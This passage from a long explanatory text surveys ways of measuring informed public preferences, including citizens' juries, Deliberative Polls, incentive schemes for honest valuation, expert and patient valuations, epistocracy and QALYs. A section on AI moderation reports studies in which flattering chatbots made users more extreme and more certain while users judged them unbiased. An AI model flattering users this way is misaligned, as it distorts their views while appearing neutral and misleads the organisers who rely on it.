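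Whoever writes the briefing has a good deal of power over the result. The economist Clive Spash goes further in *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice* (2007), where he holds that no set of information is ever neutral. The usual safeguard is to have opponents oversee the material together. For the citizens' jury on the fens, held in Ely, VALSE had an advisory group that included a farmers' union and a bird charity, along with local government, a countryside agency, a college and residents. The union and the charity are likely to catch each other's exaggerations, but less likely to notice an option that neither has thought of. In Ely, the jurors themselves came up with the idea of a wholesale market for local produce.

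### What the polls found

Between 1996 and 1998, Fishkin ran Deliberative Polls for Texas electric utilities, which were planning their future power supply under a state process called integrated resource planning. After deliberating, significantly more participants agreed that investing in energy efficiency and renewable power was worth higher costs. Because the question mentioned higher costs, the change is harder to dismiss as vague approval of clean energy. The results led to a higher renewable portfolio standard, a rule on how much power must come from renewable sources. Texas went on to get a relatively large share of its electricity from wind, though partly because the state has a lot of wind.

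In 2019, the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University and the Helena Group organised America in One Room, a weekend event where a representative sample of 526 Americans discussed several national issues. Participants generally moved towards the political centre, and the effect lasted at least a year, which makes it less likely that they were just being polite to the people in the room. But a move to the centre isn't necessarily an improvement, because the better answer to some questions may lie nearer one end. Gains in knowledge, like those about foreign aid in the 2003 poll, are clearer evidence that participants learned something.

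In the mid-to-late 2000s, Fishkin's team selected a representative sample of Zeguo, a Chinese township of about 120,000 people, to deliberate about public works over one to three days. The local government carried out the participants' recommendations. Most accounts describe the trial as successful, and the process later expanded to cover the annual budget. Fishkin doesn't recommend the method for every decision, since an emergency may leave no time to recruit anyone.

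Cost is a more common obstacle. To get a representative group into one building, organisers may have to pay for hotels, childcare, moderators and participants' time. Enríquez and colleagues note that these costs limit even well-funded events to a few hundred people. Online events avoid travel, but some participants need a better connection, a newer device or technical help.

Paying these costs also reduces the risk that only keen or well-off people will attend. The first poll lets organisers check whether attendees differ in age, income or initial opinion from those who stayed away, but it can't rule out differences that nobody measured. If people who enjoy argument are more likely both to attend and to change their minds, the second poll will overstate how much the rest of the public would change theirs.

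### Citizens' juries and agreed verdicts

A citizens' jury gives up statistical precision for more time on a single question. According to IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, an independent moderator chairs the discussion, and the jurors then give a "verdict" on what should happen.

The jury that Kenyon and Hanley organised in the Scottish Borders met for three days and an evening in December 1998. Ten witnesses, from bodies including the local council, the Forestry Commission and the tourist board, each spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and answered questions for 30 to 40. The 11 jurors also met without witnesses. They agreed on their recommendations by consensus and approved the report before the researchers sent it out.

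An agreed verdict is a different kind of result from an average of private answers. Suppose three people think a region should spend nothing, £10 and £50 per head on a forest. The average is £20, which none of them supports, though publishing the individual answers would show how far apart they started. To reach a verdict, they might instead agree to plant the forest if farmers approve and visitors stay on marked paths. All three can accept those conditions, which no average could express.

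The jurors in the Borders attached conditions of this kind. They wanted people to have access to the floodplain forest but worried that visitors would damage it, so they recommended arrangements for careful access. They also wanted each environmental project to fit into a regional plan, with projects meant to attract tourists placed on less sensitive land. At first they were concerned about who would fund and manage the forest in later years, and considered proposing a trust fund. They worried less after a community member assured them that local people were fully involved. Jurors can question a witness, which survey respondents can't do, but one persuasive witness can also influence the whole jury.

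Spash cites the political scientist Hugh Ward, who warns that pressure to reach consensus can become coercive and that the public may need to know when a group fails to agree. Spash also quotes the philosopher Alan Holland, who doubts that people committed to their values should give them up because a facilitator wants an agreement. The private questionnaire in a Deliberative Poll reduces this pressure, since participants can change their minds or refuse to without telling the group. *Rights or rituals?* (2001), an article based on a jury in Wales, suggests that supporters overstate how much informed deliberation juries provide.

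Recruitment is often a weakness too. Kenyon and Hanley recruited their jurors from survey respondents who had said they would attend a meeting, because this was cheap. They acknowledge that a random draw from the electoral register would have been better.

### Why the Ely verdict had no price

The Ely jury met in July 1997. A market research company had recruited its 16 members door to door, seeking a cross-section of the local population. Aldred and Jacobs (2000) evaluated the jury in *Citizens and wetlands*. One of the study's main aims was to find out whether a jury lets people express views that a valuation survey misses, such as views about right and wrong or the common good.

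The jurors gave reasons for their choices. They backed the large reserve, which they pictured as a "semi-wilderness" where conservationists could reintroduce beavers, otters and wild boar. They also backed the farmers' smaller schemes because they thought small incentives could get landowners to do a good deal. They doubted the claims of the recreation centre's backers about visitor numbers and jobs. They made detailed recommendations about coordination and money for the options they supported. VALSE reports that local councillors came to see the exercise as worthwhile.

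The researchers had planned to test how group discussion affected individual willingness to pay. According to Spash, who worked on the survey, they treated the two studies separately because the jury's open-ended results were so different from the survey's fixed question. A survey respondent could offer £20 without saying whether she preferred one large reserve or many small ponds, while the jurors could endorse both and never put a value on either.

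This means nobody can subtract one result from the other to find the effect of deliberation. Even if the jurors had named a sum, it would have been unclear whether they meant what they would personally give or what the government should spend. A clean comparison would require asking two similar groups the same payment question after letting only one of them deliberate.

### Valuation workshops

Valuation workshops try to provide both reasons and a price. Spash uses the name "deliberative monetary valuation" for methods that combine group discussion with a question about money, and sorts them by who answers and whose payment the answer concerns. The questions in this table illustrate his four types:

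| | Individual value | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant answers alone | "What would you pay?" | "What do you think the region should pay?" |
| The group answers together | "What should each household pay?" | "What should the region pay?" |

Most theorists of the method want the group to decide on a social value together. Many practical studies instead let people talk and then ask each of them what they would pay. Those answers are easier to compare with those from an ordinary survey, but they still have to be added up, so a richer household can count for more.

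The Borders workshops were of this individual kind. Kenyon and Hanley wrote to 500 random addresses, chose 44 people from those who replied, and paid each of them £20. The groups ranked the forest project's good points and problems, and also suggested solutions. Before the discussion, 34% could not say what they would pay, and only two of them gave a figure afterwards.

When the researchers showed participants the total from the earlier survey, some said that nobody could put a value on such a project. Others wanted to know what it would cost before judging the figure, or thought that the government, the lottery or the European Union should pay. In the survey, the researchers had classed 29% of respondents as protesters and left them out of the average. A workshop at least gives such people a chance to explain their objections.

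A study of goose conservation in Scotland by Douglas Macmillan and colleagues gave people more time. Participants attended two one-hour meetings a week apart and noted their thoughts in a diary in between. Some didn't come back, and Spash complains that it is unclear what happened at the second meeting, since the researchers apparently collected some answers by telephone and post. Average willingness to pay was lower than in a standard survey. It would have been even lower with everyone included if the people who dropped out cared less about geese than those who stayed, but nobody can tell whether they cared less or more.

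Macmillan and colleagues worried that people with more time would work out a "fair" donation instead of the most they would pay, and they wanted moderators to discourage this. Spash accepts that this makes sense in standard economics, where a valuation is supposed to be the price at which someone would trade. But he thinks it conflicts with putting people in a group, because supporters of deliberation expect them to consider what is fair. Suppose a participant would pay up to £40 for geese but answers £10 because she thinks that is her fair share. Economists would see her answer as a mistake, while supporters of deliberation would see it as considered. More careful moderation won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what participants should be asked.

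### Juries of consumers

In *The Human Side of Mechanism Design* (2007), the economist Daniel McFadden proposes that a government considering a public project draw a random jury of consumers and ask each of them what the project is worth. He tries to give them an incentive to answer honestly. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had suggested such juries in 1979. Unlike a citizens' jury, McFadden's jury needn't discuss anything. Jurors answer separately, which he counts as an advantage because it gives them less opportunity to form coalitions.

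Like Bowen, he would rather draw a random sample than ask everyone and hear only from those who reply. He adds that the planner should pay the people chosen enough to take part. He assumes that in the United States in 2007 it cost about $5 to contact someone and $60 to interview them, and that the share who agree to take part depends on the fee m, in dollars, as follows:

participation = (0.01 + 0.19m) / (1 + 0.2m).

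To see why participation matters, suppose that the jurors value a project at $40 on average and that nobody values it at less than $0 or more than $100. The people who refused could be anywhere in that range. The last column of this table shows how high or low the true average could be, if the jurors' own average stays at $40 whatever the fee:

| Fee | Share who take part | Cost per juror | Possible population average |
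|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | about 50% | $75 | $20 to $70 |
| $25 | about 80% | $91 | $32 to $52 |
| $170 | 92.5% | $235 | $37 to $44.50 |

A $5 fee is the cheapest way to recruit each participant, but if the project costs $45 per person, the result doesn't show whether to build it. With the $170 fee, the result rules out building it even in the worst case.

McFadden considers a community of 240,000 people whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the planner wants protection against the worst case, the best choice is a $170 fee and a jury of 65, which comes to about $15,300. Compared with knowing everyone's true values, the expected loss from using this jury is 20 cents per person, or about 1.6% of what the community could expect to gain. A small jury is enough because it is likely to err only when the decision is close, and then a mistake does little harm.

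Much lower fees would be enough if the planner could make stronger assumptions about the people who refuse. In another version, the planner offers half of those invited $4 and the other half $6. If the extra people who accept $6 tend to value the project less, the planner can use that pattern to estimate what those who refused would have said. A jury of 115 then does even better, with an expected loss of about 7 cents a head. But this assumes that the pattern continues among people who would refuse even $6, and the planner can't observe them.

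### Paying people to tell the truth

People who agree to serve still need a reason to answer honestly. Samuelson objected that people will understate how much they value a park if officials charge them according to their answers. McFadden considers two ways to avoid this problem.

The first comes from work by Theodore Groves, Edward Clarke, Green and Laffont. The project goes ahead if the jury's average stated value exceeds the cost per person. Each juror's tax then depends on what the others said:

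juror's tax = (number of jurors × cost per person) − total value stated by the other jurors.

Suppose three jurors value a row of trees at $30, $10 and $5, and planting it costs the town $12 per person. Their stated values total $45, more than 3 × $12 = $36, so the town plants the trees. Each juror pays $36 minus the sum of the other two jurors' stated values. The first pays $36 − $15 = $21, the second pays $36 − $35 = $1, and the third pays $36 − $40 = −$4, so she receives $4. Each juror gains $9 after these payments.

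A juror can't lower her own tax by lying, because her answer isn't used to calculate it. She can only change whether the project happens. If the first juror said $20 instead of $30, the total would fall to $35, the town wouldn't plant the trees, and she would lose her $9 gain. If she valued the trees at $20, saying $30 would get them planted, but she would pay $21 for them.

The three jurors together pay only $18, half of their $36 share, and the town's other residents have to cover the difference. This is another of McFadden's reasons for using a jury, since nobody would be left to cover the difference if everyone in town were a juror.

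The second method adapts an auction designed by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. Each juror states the highest cost per person at which she would vote for the project. Officials then announce the actual cost, and the more jurors who support the project at that cost, the more likely it is to go ahead. If it does, everyone pays the actual cost, whatever they said. A juror who values the trees at $30 but says $20 will count as a no if the actual cost is $25, which she would have been willing to pay. If she says $40, she will count as a yes at $35 and may have to pay more than the trees are worth to her.

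This is easier to explain, but like a referendum it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so at $12 per person, only one in three people would vote for the trees.

Both methods work only if jurors understand them. In a revised version of *The Human Side of Mechanism Design*, McFadden (2008) reviews laboratory studies in which the first method failed to produce widespread honesty in small, untrained juries. Honesty increased sharply when people received training and detailed information about the payoffs. It also appears to decline in larger juries, where each person has less chance of changing the result. With the second method, small juries answered fairly honestly after training.

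The people in these studies were learning how their answers affected their payments, which is different from learning what a marsh does. Someone might need to learn both. McFadden himself isn't sure the incentives are worth the trouble in ordinary surveys, where it is hard to train people or pay them much. A hypothetical question that appeals to people's honesty may work as well as an incentive they don't notice.

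### Moderating and summarising with AI

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could make group discussion much cheaper, because adding a participant costs little once the software exists. Organisers of online Deliberative Polls have already used an AI moderator for groups of ten, and participants in one evaluation rated it as effective as human moderators. Participants can judge whether they had a fair chance to speak, but they may not notice that an important argument never came up.

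Other uses affect what participants write or think. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) in which a language model suggested politer ways to phrase messages in conversations between political opponents. The conversations improved, but people's views on policy didn't change. In a 2025 study by Enríquez, a model prompted people to give arguments for their own positions, without adding information. Their positions became less extreme. Their arguments got no better, so the change apparently came from thinking more about other perspectives. If so, an AI moderator could shift opinion without correcting any factual errors.

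Enríquez and colleagues also warn about models that flatter users. In experiments they cite, chatbots that agreed with users made them more extreme and more certain, but the users thought these chatbots were unbiased. An organiser who chose a moderator by user satisfaction might therefore pick one that made the discussion worse.

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, goes further and drafts a statement for the group. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model uses these to propose a statement they might all accept. They can criticise the draft, and the system revises it. The result resembles a jury's verdict, but the participants don't have to write it or necessarily persuade one another.

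Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between software that finds agreement in what people have already written and software that generates the agreement itself. They warn that the second kind may replace the discussion it is supposed to help. Zhu and colleagues (2025) later found that AI summaries of deliberation consistently under-represented minority views and changed with the order in which the model received the contributions. A consensus statement that under-represented minority views would make a group look more united than it was.

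One way to avoid rewriting people's views is to select a few of their own statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared rules for this on data from the online platform Remesh. If 60 participants from a town and 40 from farms each approve only statements from their own side, software that picks the five most popular statements could take all five from the town.

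A standard called justified representation prevents this. When the software selects k statements from n people, any group of at least n/k people who all approve some statement must include someone who approves a selected one. Here n/k is 100/5 = 20, so the 40 farmers must get at least one statement, but one is enough even though they make up 40% of the participants. A stricter, "balanced" version requires each selected statement to represent about the same number of people, which here suggests two statements for the farmers.

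Hafid and colleagues added a rule against choosing near-duplicates. Their method gave the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity when the software selected only about one to five statements. But no rule did best on every measure, and a rule that favours consensus can leave out a minority that another rule would include. Platforms seldom tell participants which rule they use, even though the rule affects the results as directly as the choice of briefing material.

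## The case for asking experts or people with experience

A weekend of briefing still leaves participants knowing far less than people who have spent years on the subject, so an organiser can instead choose respondents who are already informed. Some know the subject from study, as an ecologist knows marshes. Others know it from experience, as a patient knows what it is like to live with an illness. The patient may know exactly how much the illness matters to her without being able to predict what a treatment will do.

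### Hausman's argument for relying on experts

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman made an influential case against asking the public to value unfamiliar public goods. Because a remote coastline has no market price to compare with survey answers, their paper *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994) proposed checking whether people's answers are consistent with one another, chiefly through adding-up tests.

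Suppose researchers question three similar groups about two marshes. The first group would pay $20 to restore marsh A. The second group learns that A is already being restored at their expense, and would pay another $18 to restore B. The third group would pay $22 to restore both. If people had consistent preferences, the third group would offer about $38, the sum of the other two answers. Economists call it an embedding effect when people offer similar amounts for things they should value differently. Diamond and Hausman knew of no contingent valuation survey that had passed such a test. Supporters of the method replied that those surveys were badly done.

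In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman wrote that he had only been dubious about the method in the 1990s, but now agreed with Diamond that it was hopeless. He named three lasting problems. People overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers show the embedding effect, which he considered the hardest problem to solve. He predicted that people would offer about as much to save Prince William Sound, where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, as to save both it and an invented "Prince Andrew Sound". This was a thought experiment, but it resembles the study in which people offered as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

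Hausman argues that contingent valuation has problems because respondents often have no stable preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He concluded that the method should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solve these problems. In a passage quoted on the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk's blog, he recommends that expert government agencies and Congress decide instead, using expert opinion to evaluate specific projects. He and Diamond had argued in 1994 that Congress would make the decision in any case, so the only choice was whether to do a survey first.

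Carson, who led the *Exxon Valdez* survey, disputes much of this evidence. He points out that people also demand more to give something up than they would pay for it when real money is involved, and by similar amounts, so the gap is not a defect of surveys. He also argues that standard economic theory predicts large differences in what people offer for a good, depending on whether they value it before or after other goods. Someone who has already paid for one marsh has less money left and may see less need for a second. This explains why the second group might offer much less than the first, but not why $20 and $18 should add up to $22, since the second group already took the first marsh into account.

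Carson's other reply is that if analysts have no survey and leave the loss of a coastline out of a cost-benefit calculation, they in effect value it at zero. If the law forbids the damage whatever the cost, the implied value is unlimited. Hausman's preference for "no number" therefore still leads to a decision about what the coast is worth, but with the figure unstated. Haab and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, also reject Hausman's conclusion, but do not claim that the method's supporters have won the debate.

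### Replacing a habitat without pricing it

Hausman gives habitat equivalency analysis as an example of what experts can do instead. After an oil spill, trustees appointed through the government or the courts work out what it would take to restore the environment. As Ascher and Steelman (2006) explain in *Valuation in the environmental policy process*, whoever caused the damage must pay for enough habitat of the same kind to make up for the loss over time. The trustees give later benefits less weight than earlier ones, as they would with money.

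In simplified form, they look for the area of new habitat at which

discounted services lost from the damaged habitat = discounted services gained from the new habitat.

Suppose a spill stops 100 acres of marsh from functioning for five years, and the marsh then recovers completely. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss is 100 × (1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + … + 1/1.03⁵), or about 458 discounted acre-years. A new marsh starts working fully in year 6 and lasts through year 30, so each acre provides about 15 discounted acre-years. The polluter must create 458 ÷ 15, or about 30.5 acres, in addition to cleaning up the original 100. If the trustees think that a new marsh does only half as much good as an old one, the requirement doubles to 61 acres.

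This method doesn't require asking the public what a marsh is worth. Scientists may be much better than a survey sample at estimating how fast the marsh will recover. But the trustees still have to decide what counts as a service. If the new marsh is excellent for fish and poor for birds, its score depends on how much weight they give each, and they can't get those weights from biology alone. The method also assumes that more marsh is the right compensation for people who lost a marsh.

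Ascher and Steelman also point out that replacing the habitat may cost more than the benefits are worth, and that there may be cheaper ways to provide the same benefits. This limit may be acceptable when a polluter owes compensation, but it makes the analysis less useful to a government choosing between a new marsh and a new clinic. Officials can use the analysis to work out how much marsh would replace a given loss, but not whether they should buy any.

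The *Exxon Valdez* case combined both approaches. Carson reports that the state of Alaska shared its $3 billion survey estimate with Exxon, and that the two sides settled for about that amount. The law required the government to spend any money it received for damage to natural resources on restoring them or acquiring similar ones. The survey may therefore have influenced how much Exxon paid, while officials decided how to spend the money.

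### Can experts say what something is worth?

Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, argues that people have an underlying demand for public goods even when no market exists for them, and that a careful survey can uncover it. He doubts that experts can say what a policy's results are worth. He also accepts, as Gibson and Burton note, that people aren't born with fixed preferences and that surveys are sensitive to context. If a preference can be real even though context affects how people express it, Hausman's evidence counts less against asking the public.

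Hausman's evidence also doesn't show that experts would give better answers than the public. The public's answers failed an adding-up test, which shows that they are inconsistent, but an ecologist asked to price one marsh and then two might be just as inconsistent.

Lusk shares some of Hausman's doubts about surveys but objects that experts are a non-random sample of the population. People often choose a field because they think it is important, so someone who has spent thirty years studying wetlands probably cares more about them than most taxpayers do. He adds that experts often disagree about what the same facts mean, as economists have about contingent valuation. Lusk would prefer new procedures that, like markets, let people learn and change their minds. He thinks a single survey is too static to do this.

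The environmental economist David Pannell argues in *Whose environmental values matter?* that governments need ecologists to explain threats and remedies, but that ecologists often recommend priorities as well, and many don't realise how much this advice reflects their own values. He cites studies which found that environmental experts' preferences often differ from the public's and tend to be "greener". But Pannell doesn't think the public's stated values should settle the matter either. People may care little about seagrass, for example, because they don't know that it feeds and shelters marine animals, steadies the sea floor and keeps the water clean.

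Scientists could describe the benefits of seagrass as results that people already care about, such as more fish, and the public could value those. Pannell agrees that this would help, but he says environmental scientists usually have limited ability to trace all the eventual benefits of a change. They value seagrass partly because they expect benefits that they can't yet specify. This complicates Gibson and Burton's plan to take beliefs from experts and values from the public, since some of what experts believe may not be in a form the public can value.

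Experts also influence the result even when officials consult the public, because they decide which benefits to measure. Ascher and Steelman describe an American rule on pollution from large livestock farms. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the rule would cost $831 million to $930 million a year and bring benefits of only $146 million to $182 million. But analysts had left out some likely benefits, such as reduced odour and better recreation near the coast, and the agency called its benefit estimate conservative. The rule went ahead because the law didn't require benefits to exceed costs. Ascher and Steelman think valuation specialists have a professional reason to play down benefits that are hard to measure, since including them could damage the specialists' credibility.

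Leaving the decision to legislators has its own bias. The economist John Loomis, whom Ascher and Steelman quote, argues that without valuation studies, politicians will hear only from people with enough at stake to attend hearings or make large campaign contributions. A survey at least gives some influence to a person who would pay $10 for a marsh but never travel to a meeting about it.

### Comparing experts' choices with the public's

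If experts and the public wanted the same things, governments could save money by asking only the experts. Rogers (2011), in *Is Choice Modelling Really Necessary?*, tested whether they do by giving both groups the same kind of survey about two marine parks in Western Australia. The parks were Ningaloo, a famous reef, and a proposed park off the Capes, a popular holiday region whose marine life was much less well known. She received complete answers from 770 members of the public and 90 marine scientists.

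Respondents repeatedly chose between three conservation programmes and doing nothing. At Ningaloo, the programmes offered different increases in coral, fish, turtles and whale sharks, and would cost each respondent $20 to $80 a year in tax. Some members of the public read a couple of sentences about each of these. Others read a few paragraphs or about a page, and the scientists received the full page. Rogers checked whether one statistical model fitted everyone's choices about as well as a separate model for each group. The difference would be significant at the 5% level if her test statistic exceeded 75.6.

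For Ningaloo it was 58.0, so she found no significant difference in how experts and the public weighed the options. In the shared model, people who took coral into account would pay about $85 a year for 5% more of it if the gain came from closing areas to visitors. Comparable increases in fish and turtles were worth about $65 and $66. Whale sharks, the park's most famous animal, were worth less in most comparisons. Experts and the public still differed in how often they chose to do nothing. Scientists who neither worked at a university nor did research at Ningaloo were more inclined than the public to keep things as they were, which is inconsistent with the view that experts are uniformly greener.

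For the Capes the statistic was 118.8, so the two groups had different preferences. Rogers suggests that public awareness helps explain why the groups agreed about one park and not the other. Only 23% of the public knew that the Capes area might become a marine park, compared with 67% of the scientists. But there were only two parks, and they also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that awareness was the cause.

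The amount of written information made no significant difference to how the public weighed the conservation options at either park. At Ningaloo, though, members of the public who received the full page were more inclined than others to choose a conservation programme over doing nothing. At the Capes, a page of text may have been too little to give someone a marine scientist's understanding, or some respondents may have skimmed it. The scientists may also have wanted different things from the public. Rogers cites an earlier study by Kenyon and Edwards-Jones in which information seemed to bring the public closer to the experts. Members of the public who received ecological data about four sites in a regional park valued the sites much as experts did. But the two groups answered different questions, since the experts ranked the sites by ecological condition and the public said what entrance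 fee they would pay.

In research by Tkac that Gibson and Burton review, wildlife students would pay more than economics students to protect the harlequin duck. Further information significantly changed what the economics students would pay but not what the wildlife students would, perhaps because the wildlife students already knew most of it. They had also chosen to study wildlife, so their higher valuations could reflect a taste for wildlife, which is Lusk's worry, as much as their knowledge.

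Officials' preferences may matter more than scientists', because officials write the policies. Carlsson and colleagues, in *Do EPA administrators recommend environmental policies that citizens want?*, gave the same choices about clean air and the sea to random samples of Swedish citizens and of administrators at Sweden's Environmental Protection Agency. The administrators would pay more than the citizens for five of the seven improvements, in some cases substantially more. But the researchers asked administrators which policy they would recommend, while citizens chose as private individuals. At work, an administrator might recommend spending more on clean air than she would want to pay herself.

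*Difference in Preferences or in Preference Orderings?* (Eggert, Kataria and Lampi, 2016) tested whether people's preferences depend on the role in which they answer. The researchers surveyed the agency's officials, the general public and recreational anglers, asking half of the respondents for their own opinion and the other half to answer as if they were policymakers. The role usually made little difference, but in one case the difference was substantial. Officials were still willing to pay the most for environmental improvements, and differences in socioeconomic characteristics didn't explain this. The study makes it less likely that officials give higher values only because their job requires it. It doesn't show whether they give higher values because they know more about the environment or because they care more about it.

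Experts and the public sometimes agree, even on technical questions. Ek, Elofsson and Lagerkvist (2022) asked Swedish citizens and municipal civil servants about ways to reduce water pollution. Both groups most often preferred direct regulation and subsidies to nutrient trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits to release substances such as nitrogen. Economists tend to favour policies that reach a target at the lowest cost, which is the main attraction of trading. A government that wanted to follow expert opinion here would have to choose between economists and the civil servants who run the policies.

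### Should knowledgeable people have more say?

In politics, giving experts more weight means giving some citizens more power than others. The philosopher David Estlund coined the term epistocracy for rule by the knowledgeable, and Jason Brennan defends the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016). Brennan argues by analogy with criminal trials, where it would be unjust to enforce a verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence or didn't understand it. An election also imposes a decision on people who haven't agreed to it, and some of them may lose their money or their lives as a result. Brennan concludes that citizens likewise have a right not to be governed by an incompetent electorate.

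Brennan considers several ways to give knowledgeable people more power. A state could require voters to pass a test of basic political knowledge, or give educated people extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861. It could keep equal voting but let a council of well-informed citizens veto bad laws. He also discusses adjusting votes statistically to estimate what an informed public would choose. He thinks any such system would make mistakes, and he would favour it only if it produced better results than democracy.

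Condorcet's theorem isn't enough to choose between the public's preferences and those of informed respondents, because real voters may not meet its conditions. A test of factual knowledge can't show whose values are better either. For example, two people who agree on every forecast for a marsh may still disagree about whether to spend money on protecting it or on a clinic.

Estlund's main objection, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), applies even if knowledgeable people would make better decisions. He calls it a fallacy to infer authority from expertise, and replies, "You might be right, but who made you boss?" A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient without having any right to force it on her. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree about who is wise enough to rule.

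Brennan replies that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, just as it disqualifies a juror. He doesn't claim that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, so he avoids the inference that Estlund attacks. But someone still has to write the test and decide what score counts as competent, and whichever party controlled the test would have a strong reason to choose questions that its own supporters could answer.

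Estlund's other objection is that the knowledgeable may not be representative. Suppose a town of 600 drivers and 400 bus passengers votes on a tax to improve the buses. If 90% of the passengers and 30% of the drivers support the tax, it passes with 360 + 180 = 540 votes out of 1,000. Now suppose that only residents who pass a test on transport policy may vote, and that 160 drivers and 40 passengers pass. If each group is divided as before, the tax gets only 36 + 48 = 84 votes out of 200 and fails, because drivers are now 80% of the voters instead of 60%.

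The town could restore the balance by weighting passengers' votes to make up 40% of the total. Estlund expects this kind of correction to fail sometimes, because educated people may share an unidentified bias, which nobody could adjust for. Brennan replies that voters mostly support what they think is good for the country, not just for themselves, so a group with few voters won't necessarily lose out. But drivers who sincerely want to help bus passengers may still misjudge what it is like to depend on the bus, and they might learn things from using it that they wouldn't learn from reports on public transport.

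### When being informed means having been ill

Health economists face this problem when they rate how bad illnesses are. To compare treatments for different conditions, they use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, a year with an illness counts as a fraction that depends on how bad people think the illness is, and death counts as 0. A treatment's benefit is the number of QALYs it adds, so the people who supply these fractions influence which treatments patients receive.

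The time trade-off is a common way to measure the value people give to living with an illness. An interviewer describes the illness and asks whether the respondent would rather live with it for 10 years or live in full health for some shorter time, and then die. The interviewer changes the shorter time until the respondent can't choose between the two. If that happens at 7 years, the value of the illness is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. A respondent who would give up only 1.5 of the 10 years gives it a value of 0.85.

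Suppose the public values a year with an illness at 0.7 QALYs and patients value it at 0.85. A cure that costs £45,000 and lasts 10 years gains 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs by the public's values, or £15,000 per QALY. By the patients' values, it gains 10 × (1 − 0.85) = 1.5 QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. For many years, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, usually set its limit between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY. The cure would therefore have been clearly good value by the public's values but borderline by the patients'.

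Patients' higher values make a cure look less worthwhile, but they make it more worthwhile to keep people with the illness alive. The table leaves out discounting and assumes that the life-extending treatment doesn't cure the illness:

| | Public's value: 0.7 | Patients' value: 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained by a 10-year cure | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cost per QALY if the cure costs £45,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 |
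| QALYs gained by 10 more years of life with the illness | 7 | 8.5 |
| Cost per QALY if those years cost £45,000 | about £6,400 | about £5,300 |

The public places a lower value on life with a disability than people who have one do. Using the public's value makes it easier to justify curing a disabled person, but harder to justify saving the life of someone whose disability has no cure, so neither group's values favour patients in every case.

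Patients and the public can value the same health condition very differently. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites research in which the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. A meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference overall, but a later one by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients' values tended to be higher. The comparisons are difficult because patients may be valuing their own lives, while members of the public are valuing a short written description.

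Adaptation is one likely reason for the gap. People who become ill learn new skills, change their routines and find other things to enjoy, and healthy people may not foresee this. Riis and colleagues (2005) asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people to record their mood on a handheld device several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, though the healthy people had expected dialysis to make people much less happy. This suggests that the public makes a factual mistake about life on dialysis that experience could correct.

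People care about more than mood, however. A patient might feel cheerful most of the time and still give up years of life to be able to travel or work again. She may also have adapted by lowering her expectations, which is close to one of Sunstein's reasons for not deferring to existing preferences. If she calls her health good because she no longer expects to climb stairs, her answer may be a poor guide to how much a cure would help her.

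Asking people with experience also doesn't settle which answer to use, because they can disagree with one another. Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, with people who had had theirs reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did. Both groups had lived with one, but the former patients could also compare it with life after the reversal. The former patients might have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients might have been making the best of their situation.

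The argument for using patients' values is that patients know what an illness is like after the first shock, while someone imagining it for ten minutes in an interview may think of little except what she would lose. The main argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the health service and any of them might need it. Before they fall ill, they can consider every condition as possible future patients, without a special interest in any one. A single sample of the public can also value every illness on the same scale, whereas each group of patients may know only its own. Some patients, including babies and people with severe dementia, can't answer at all.

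NICE asks patients to describe their own health on a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and discomfort, and anxiety and depression. It then uses values from a representative sample of the public to turn each description into a number. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, which decides which medicines the state will subsidise, has said it prefers values from people who have the condition. A drug could therefore look like better value in one country than in the other even if it worked equally well and cost the same in both.

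NICE's arrangement resembles Gibson and Burton's proposal, with patients in the place of the ecologists. But five headings can't convey everything that patients know. A patient can report moderate pain and trouble walking, but not that she has found a job she can do sitting down. Brazier and colleagues (2005) suggest giving the public more information about what patients experience, including how they adapt, before asking for values. If a respondent then raised her value from 0.7 to 0.85, she might have corrected a mistaken forecast about her own life with the illness, or she might have adopted the patients' lower expectations. We couldn't tell which from the number alone.

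## Estimating informed opinion from survey data

Recruiting and briefing a representative sample is expensive, and experts and patients may differ from everyone else in ways other than knowledge. Political scientists have a cheaper method that requires no briefing. Any large opinion survey includes some people who know a lot about politics and many who know little. Researchers use the differences between their answers to estimate what the whole population would say if everyone were well informed. They call the result "enlightened preferences", though "simulated informed opinion" is a plainer name, since the result is calculated and nobody has expressed it.

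### How the estimate works

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied the method to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). Scott Althaus used it on policy questions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) and in his book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). The method requires a survey that records each person's opinion, how much they know about politics, and characteristics such as age, income, education, race and religion.

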